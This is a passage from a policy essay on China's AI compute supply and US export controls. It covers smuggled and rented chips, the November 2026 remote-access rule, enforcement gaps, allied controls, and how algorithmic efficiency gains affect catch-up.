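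The H200 would make far more difference to training. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates it almost six times as powerful as an H20, so a million H200s would add more compute than Huawei's entire 2026 output. Washington takes a 25 per cent cut of the sales it allows, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its April count because nobody had confirmed the orders, and Beijing has discouraged purchases.

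Huang said that restricting sales could strengthen Chinese chipmakers. But the Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so imports would add to China's total compute without displacing Chinese chips. This argument is convincing while memory chips are scarce, but less so for the 2030s.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of the compute in China at the time, and the top of the range would be more than half.

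Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusts for smuggling that never came to light. Epoch guesses that 25 per cent of smuggling is exposed, but allows for anything from 10 to 80. If every allegation were true, that range alone would put the total between 375,000 and 3 million. After discounting for false allegations and chips that never reached China, Epoch estimates 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each sells, and gives 700,000.

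Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors have charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro in a case involving $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and reporters found that tens of thousands of chips were apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. One more case of that size would change the estimates considerably. News of the Supermicro charges led ChinaTalk to raise its middle estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk's total for 2024 and 2025 is lower than Epoch's, mostly because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and faster generation.

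### Rented chips and the countries that host them

*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports that the Institute for Progress expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November. The estimates of quantity are closer, and all of those for 2026 put rented compute at 1 to 1.2 million H100 equivalents. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) warned that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's own, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's April estimate.

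Rented chips are especially useful for training because they are modern and sit together in large clusters. By ChinaTalk's count, they make up a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, which is more than their share of all compute. Their distance from China should matter little, because during training the chips exchange data mostly with one another, inside the data centre. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large-scale training at all, because of the communication delay.

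Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is on the Indonesian island of Batam. Together, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted another 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These would have roughly doubled the rented pool, but American officials returned the applications without a decision.

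Singapore matters mainly for the intermediaries based there, such as Megaspeed, rather than for its own data centres. The American rule of November 2026 names Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as places from which chips might be diverted to China. Several economies in Asia and the Middle East plan large expansions of data-centre capacity (Federal Reserve, 2026), so new hosts could appear elsewhere. Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States itself, as the rule does not yet cover such rentals.

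Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other companies do. ByteDance probably does too. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed company with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks that company is ByteDance.

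### Which chips trained which models

Published weights contain some evidence of where this compute went. Before training, a developer fills a model with random-looking starting values, whose pattern depends on the number of processing cores in the chip that generates them. Some of these values survive training, and UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, compared them with the patterns that different chips produce. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 of these cores, and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

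The group reported in November that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China without a licence. It had also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time.

The match shows which kind of chip created the starting values. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the group as saying that the match "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwells also did the training. The match also can't show where the chips were. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in February a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, but the pattern would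 look the same if DeepSeek had rented them abroad.

Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that no outside group has yet fully repeated the tests on physical chips. It adds that the latest models tested from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper chips, and that the delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on chips of its own design.

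Huawei's chips have a weaker record in training. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as its main platform for training V5 in 2027, which will be a good test of how much Huawei's chips have improved.

UnemploymentLabs estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months of training, though it has little confidence in its chip counts. Even 10,000 Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, would be only half a per cent of China's compute. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve than to prevent a single large training run.

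### Is Chinese compute cheap?

Chinese developers sell access to their models cheaply, but their compute is expensive. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that sanctions had raised its cost by about 60 per cent, which means a given budget buys only about 62 per cent as much. According to public reports, Chinese companies also spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips that year. If American companies did not pay the extra 60 per cent, they bought about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies.

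Whether Huawei's chips are good value depends on what a developer does with them. Epoch compares Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, for which it has to assume a price:

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | About $40,000 | About $20,000 (assumed) |
| **4-bit operations per second** | 13,500 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| **Operations per second per dollar** | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion |
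| **Memory bandwidth** | 8 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second |
| **Bandwidth per dollar** | 0.2 gigabytes per second | 0.2 gigabytes per second |

For arithmetic-heavy work, such as most training, a dollar spent on Nvidia's chip buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic. Memory bandwidth matters more when a model is generating an answer, because its weights have to be read from memory repeatedly, and for that work the two chips may be equally good value. In practice, Nvidia's better software probably gives it an advantage in both kinds of work.

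American companies are also spending far more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and the main Chinese ones about $102 billion. Some analysts estimate that Chinese spending is growing slightly faster, at more than 80 per cent a year compared with roughly 76 per cent, but at those rates the sevenfold gap would take decades to close.

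### What abundant electricity can make up for

Even free electricity would save too little to change this. If a B300 and its share of the cooling draw a constant 2 kilowatts at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour (both figures are illustrative), the electricity costs about $7,000 over five years. Matching the B300's arithmetic speed would take almost seven Ascend 950DTs, which would cost about $95,000 more than the B300.

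China's real advantage is the amount of electricity it can generate. Haag puts its generating capacity at about 3,200 gigawatts, against 1,293 in the United States, and says China added 429 gigawatts in 2024. The Institute for Progress's forecast for China in 2027 is 8.8 million H100s, which, at the power draw Sastry and colleagues give, would need 11 gigawatts before cooling. Even if cooling and less efficient chips tripled that, it would be about 1 per cent of China's capacity.

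This electricity surplus lets China use chips that American companies might find too wasteful. Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them, and plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year. Chan notes that these systems use power less efficiently than comparable American ones.

But, as Qian points out, power cannot replace missing chips, and cheap power does not guarantee a useful data centre. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Developers had put some of the data centres in rural areas, where land and energy are cheap but responses to users are slow, and others did not meet industry standards.

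The United States could end up with more chips than it can power. Data centres use about 8.9 per cent of its electricity, against 2.3 per cent in China, and Haag thinks it is unclear whether American supply will keep up with demand. If it doesn't, America's lead in working compute could be smaller than its lead in chips.

### 2027 and 2028

The Institute for Progress expects China's total AI compute to rise from 4.6 million H100 equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips. Rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, accounting for more than 40 per cent of the increase. The forecast came out in October, before Washington restricted such rentals. If rented compute stayed at 1 million and nothing else changed, the total would reach 7 million.

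Chinese industry forecasts appear to be lower than the Institute for Progress's, which implies about 6 million H100 equivalents inside China in 2027. IDC and the server maker Inspur expect 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026 and 10,524.3 by 2030, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. A constant annual growth rate between those figures would give about 3,700 exaflops in 2027, or 3.7 million H100 equivalents if the forecast uses 16-bit arithmetic.

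Huawei's AI chip output over the next two years depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly output of wafers for HBM to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100 equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, barely more than its total for 2026, when it still had stocks of foreign HBM. Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million a year by then.

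Epoch's calculation shows why more memory alone doesn't close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte. The total computing power of the chips it produces is therefore nearly 200 times that of the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in speed per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much computing power.

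Huawei could exceed this by smuggling HBM or by using slower memory in more of its chips. If it smuggled ten times its Chinese supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output, but Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Huawei has also brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, according to ServerNews. The earlier launch helps developers waiting for a better chip but does not increase the supply of memory.

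China's prospects improve after 2030. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production. In 2025, the AI Futures Project thought China might be able to make significant numbers of AI chips in the early 2030s if America kept enforcing its export controls as loosely as it did then, or in the late 2030s if America enforced them strictly and extended them to more equipment and components. A slowdown of a year or two starting now would end before then, but a ten-year pause would not.

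## What export controls can and cannot do

Until about 2030, China's supply of compute will depend largely on what the United States and its allies let Chinese companies buy, rent and build. Export controls slow those companies, but they don't slow the frontier, because American developers set it. In the arithmetic of the lead, controls lower China's speed *q* but don't change America's speed *p*. They help a slowdown only if American developers use the longer lead to slow down, or if the United States gives up controls in exchange for limits on Chinese training.

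Export controls may even speed up frontier AI development. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* points out that chips Chinese companies can no longer rent in South-East Asia could go to American companies, which have trouble building data centres at home. Controls could also free up memory for newer chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that, if the supply of the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together would have 1.7 times the computing power of those H200s. On these figures, refusing to sell H200s to China gives Nvidia's other customers more compute than China loses, and only a domestic limit would stop American developers from using it to go faster.

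### From the first rule to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the October 2022 export control rule on AI chips. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Nvidia responded by slightly modifying the H100 and selling it to China as the H800, which stayed on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it.

In October 2023 BIS stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and began using performance density, a measure of computing power relative to chip size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS also extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop dealers there from passing chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new test.

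The purpose of the controls also widened. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) referred to China's ability to modernise its military. The December 2024 rules, which added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

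The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers and set quotas for the middle tier in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export rules. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard quota as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 advanced chips. An agreement between governments could double that quota. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

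The US government has changed its policy on direct chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then let them resume in August in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export it case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to US customers. By then, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which would provide about as much compute as a laboratory the size of OpenAI has, though Beijing restricted purchases.

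Trump has since suggested he could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the US sold each generation late, Chinese developers would still have worse chips than American developers but could partly compensate by buying more of them.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent the computing power of chips that these rules stopped them from buying. The October 2023 rule barred sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention selling the chips' computing power as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

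BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China. Companies headquartered in Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran, count in the same way, as do companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or any of these places.

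A supplier must collect the checks that a data centre runs on its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. The National Law Review (2026) explains that the rule also applies after delivery, so a data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get permission even for chips it already has. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that renting through a middleman doesn't avoid the rule, because it also covers customers outside China who train or supply models for Chinese companies.

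Data centres that already rent significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case.

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require a separate licence, whoever will use the chips. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its Malaysian data centre without this licence, but it would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power there to a Chinese company.

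The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad, and it formally ends the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. Washington has thus replaced a plan to ration chips to most of the world with one aimed at China and the countries through which chips reach it.

### How small 12,000,000 TPP is

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold is therefore 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s.

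A cluster of 200,000 H100s has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3.2 billion, 264 times the threshold. A training run that takes this cluster a month would take 758 H100s, roughly the number at the threshold, about 22 years. The threshold is also less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that the Diffusion Rule let a customer order each year without a licence.

The rule also bars a Chinese developer from training one large model by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites, because it counts data centres that share work over a network as a single pool. The developer might still be able to rent separate small clusters to run finished models, since different sites can answer different users without working together.

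### Ways around the rule

The largest gap in export controls is that they do not cover Chinese companies that rent chips located in the United States, because those chips have not left the country. ChinaTalk expects the US government to clarify this.

Suppliers also need no licence for compute that a customer uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance probably rents a lot of compute in Johor, and it runs one of the world's largest recommender systems in TikTok. An inspector would have to confirm that the same chips are never used to train a chatbot. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the exception could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if officials read it broadly. Katten notes that the rule's introduction contradicts the exception, saying such data centres need a licence after 90 days.

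The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

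BIS now argues that since 2023 the phrase "for an entity" has covered rentals in which a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke this older rule to report themselves. This interpretation gives BIS a second legal argument against the largest rentals, but many of the companies advised to report themselves had thought they were acting legally.

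Enforcement is the greater uncertainty. The Commerce Department has to enforce the rule, but BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ChinaTalk reports that critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling a crackdown, and that Trump has pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of the controls. But the United States is sending more export control officers to its embassies, and the historian Chris Miller told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make a large difference.

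The record so far gives reason to doubt how well export controls are enforced. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records only in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that B300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

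### Where Washington needs its allies

Controls on chip exports and rentals affect how much compute China can get now, while controls on chipmaking machines affect how much it can make for itself in the 2030s. The United States depends on the Netherlands and Japan for the machine controls. Both countries had introduced their own restrictions by October 2023, when BIS extended the US list of controlled machines, apparently to match theirs.

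Besides using persuasion, Washington claims authority under its "foreign direct product" rules over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In December 2024 it extended this claim to foreign chipmaking machines containing any American chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also told exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the claim therefore reaches almost every chipmaking machine in the world. But the strictest limits apply only to certain machines and to listed Chinese factories.

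Allied limits still seem to fall short of what many in Congress want. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which Amodei supports, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If the United States tightened its own rules without the Dutch and Japanese, American toolmakers would lose sales and Chinese factories could buy the machines elsewhere.

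Taiwan is supposed to keep its factories from making chips for Chinese companies on the restricted list, but it failed on a large scale at least once, when Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced processors from TSMC. *The H20 Problem* says American officials were assessing a $1 billion fine against TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more thoroughly, but the rule let factories and packaging companies clear some Chinese-designed chips themselves. The November 2026 rule removes most of that authority. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

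South Korea matters mainly because of its memory chips. The American rule of December 2024 cut China off from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that SK Hynix and Samsung make. The two companies probably lose little while the worldwide shortage lasts, because they can sell the memory to other customers. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers give up sales in China, which is building many new chip factories. None of these allies has a leading AI company that benefits from the controls, and all of them trade with China and could face its retaliation.

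South-East Asian governments have less reason to help. Malaysia is on good terms with Beijing and welcomes data centres. Both Malaysia and Singapore have investigated shipments that may have gone on to other countries. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Threats may produce formal cooperation, but American officials still need local police and customs officers to find the chips.

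### What the controls have achieved so far

Chinese developers behave as if chips were scarce. ByteDance and Alibaba sought H200s for data centres abroad, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. They probably would not have done so if they had enough good chips at home.

It is harder to show that the shortage has slowed the development of their models. Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind American ones, by ChinaTalk's estimate, after four years of controls. This doesn't show that export controls can't work, because the controls had large holes. Over those years, Chinese companies bought the H800 and the H20 legally, rented newer chips abroad and smuggled others.

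Controls also take a long time to work. A chip bought before a ban can train models for years afterward, and Huawei has kept using stockpiled foreign HBM for nearly two years since the December 2024 ban. Supporters can therefore explain a lack of results by saying that the effect is still to come, which is sometimes true but makes their claim hard to test.

ChinaTalk has made a checkable forecast of how much later China's frontier compute (chips in clusters of more than 2,000) will reach a given level because of the November rule. By the end of 2028, each 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule blocks adds a little over a month to the delay. The headline forecast of six months therefore implies that the rule blocks somewhat more than half of Chinese rentals.

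A simple formula shows why the delay is limited even if enforcement is strict. If a country's compute multiplies by *g* every year, and controls keep it a fraction *c* below its previous path, it reaches each level ln(1/(1 − *c*))/ln *g* years late:

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute grows 1.9 times a year | Delay if it grows 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2 months | 1 month |
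| **20%** | 4 months | 2 months |
| **33%** | 8 months | 4 months |
| **50%** | 13 months | 8 months |

The middle column uses roughly the growth rate that the Institute for Progress expected for China between 2026 and 2027. Rentals are about a fifth of China's compute and a third of its frontier compute. At that rate, losing all of them would set China back four months in total compute and eight months in frontier compute. ChinaTalk's model gives a delay of a little over ten months for frontier compute if the rule blocks every rental. One reason for the longer delay may be that rentals were growing faster than the rest of China's compute.

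Delaying China's compute by six months would add at most about six months to the American lead in models, and probably less, because Chinese developers can copy and distil. If the lead grew by the full six months, an American slowdown could delay the frontier by 13 months instead of seven before China caught up. If it grew by only three, the slowdown could delay the frontier by 10 months. That is a substantial contribution from one regulation, but it falls well short of the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

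### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

Huang and others argue that controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese designers now sell a large share of the AI chips in their home market. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites Chinese experts who predict that the new rule will not stop China's steady development in AI.

Chip controls surely strengthen demand for Huawei's chips, but a shortage of supplies, especially memory, is Huawei's current limit. More revenue will eventually help Chinese suppliers expand, which is why the controls on chipmaking equipment matter. Selling China both chips and the machines to make replacements would be the worst combination for a long slowdown.

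Selling more American chips might not keep China dependent on them. Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, and it would have reason to seek independence as long as Washington could cut off supplies again. Export controls may have made that effort more urgent, but China would probably continue it even if the controls ended now.

The objection is stronger for longer slowdowns. During a ten-year pause, Chinese companies would have time to build their own supply chain, and American controls would lose most of their effect before the pause ended.

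### Do controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

A related objection is that a shortage forces Chinese developers to find better methods, which they keep after the shortage ends. A shortage probably does lead them to do more research on saving compute. But to offset the loss of a third of its chips, a developer needs methods 1.5 times as efficient as those it would have had without the shortage.

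The controls would backfire only if the shortage produced more than that additional gain. The shortage itself makes this harder, because researchers need chips to test new methods. American developers can also copy any method that Chinese developers publish and run it on more chips. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect less from the controls than to abandon them.

### Retaliation through rare earths

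China can respond to controls more forcefully by restricting its exports of rare earths. On 29 September 2025, Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. Under a deal announced on 1 November, Washington suspended its six-week-old rule for a year from 10 November, according to International Trade Insights (2025), and China shelved its own measures.

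Beijing made the same threat after the US restricted remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that on 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures "if the US persists". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* says the ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in Chinese companies' trade with foreign companies.

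When Trump and Xi met two days later, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned chips. James Chen of Tamkang University told CNA that Beijing had prepared for the worst but would rather keep a low profile and wait for Washington's next move.

One reply to the objection is that retaliation also harms China. Each time Beijing cuts off rare earths, it gives other countries a reason to develop their own mines and refineries, just as American controls encourage Chinese chipmakers. Trump was promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to do this on the day the ministry made its threat. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep this leverage during any slowdown that starts soon.

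Beijing's restraint in November also suggests that it will tolerate some tightening, though perhaps not all of it. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment were likely to be "a pretty big red line". Yet those limits would do the most to delay Chinese self-sufficiency. CNA cites American media reports that Trump has already put off tougher chip limits. Supporters of a long slowdown would need him, or his successor, to impose such limits and keep them through a dispute over rare earths.

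The dispute may resume soon. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and foreign data centres must have their licences by 17 February. Until American officials start granting or refusing those licences, Beijing cannot know how much compute it could lose.

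## Whether better algorithms can replace chips

How long a chip shortage holds Chinese developers back depends on how fast algorithms become more efficient. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 2-fold to 60-fold.

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute an old and a new method need for the same result. If the old one needs 10²⁴ operations and the new one needs a quarter of that, efficiency has improved fourfold. Despite its name, this measure also includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the improvement, since developers now filter web text heavily and generate extra text for the tasks they care about.

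### What the estimates measure

The most cited estimate is that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard text datasets. They fitted a scaling law with an added term for the date and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months. The uncertainty range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of roughly 6 to 2 times a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range.

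This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and leaves out later stages such as the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. One of the paper's authors accepts in the Epoch essay that this assumption could have badly distorted the result.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the models' scores on 38 tests. They assume that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each family with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297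 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result is fragile because *k* is estimated from only twelve Llama models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, and using Llama 3.1 gives 20 times, with a full range of 1 to 50.

A follower may care more about how quickly the compute needed to match a leader's existing capabilities falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this by tracking the least compute any developer has used to reach each of several capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, the median improvement was 16× per year, and a weighted average was about 60×. These rates include gains from later training and distillation, so some of the improvement comes from the leader's own models.

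The rates for individual capability levels run from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests that a few unusual models have a large influence. A critic objected that developers had trained some early models, such as Grok 3, wastefully, which made later models look efficient. Excluding Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. The MIRI researcher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. When asked for the same kind of forecast, the critic gave about 13, so the two agreed that catching up is much faster than 3 times a year.

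Part of the compute that better algorithms save in training is used up when people run the models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40 times per year. But it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it takes more compute to run. A country short of chips would save compute once, in training, but use more on every question.

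Amodei guessed in 2025 that better algorithms were raising efficiency about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Epoch essay estimates a tenfold yearly gain across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times.

### How long a compute limit holds

Suppose a capability needs *R* times as much compute as a developer has, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the capability needs *R*/*g*ᵗ times the developer's compute, so the developer reaches it after ln(*R*)/ln(*g*) years.

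| Compute gap (*R*) | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5, roughly the gap between the two countries** | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| **16, the gap between leading laboratories** | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| **100, a cheat with 1,000 hidden chips repeating a run that took 100,000** | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

The rates in the bottom row would make a long pause harder to sustain. Unless the pause also slowed research, the cheat would need between two and four years at these rates, compared with nearly seven if efficiency only doubled each year.

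These are times to reach today's frontier, but the frontier keeps moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both sides kept up that growth and shared methods that became three times as efficient each year, each side's effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would reach today's frontier in about a year. By then the leader would still have 16 times as much effective compute, so the follower would stay about a year behind indefinitely. To overtake the leader, it would have to add chips faster or find methods the leader doesn't have.

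China's current lag of six or seven months is shorter than the formula gives with *g* = 3. The formula leaves out what Chinese developers learn directly from American models, and the gap in compute for a single training run may be well below 16-fold.

### Access and performance

Better algorithms let more developers reach a given capability, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. They also let the developer with the most compute build more capable models, which the paper calls the performance effect. An algorithm that halves the cost of training a good model helps a small laboratory build one, but it also doubles OpenAI's effective compute.

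Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found signs of both effects in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The minimum compute needed for a modest score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. For the best models, however, compute accounted for between 77 and 88 per cent of performance. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, while methods shared across the field had improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

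So better methods have substituted well for chips when a developer wanted to match an old model, but poorly when it wanted to build the best one. The finding about the best models may be out of date. When the period studied by Mertens and colleagues ended, the best model was GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, and Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 times on some science and mathematics tests. Mertens and colleagues also relied on a single test, so they could have missed improvements that did not raise scores on it.

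### Gains that only large developers get

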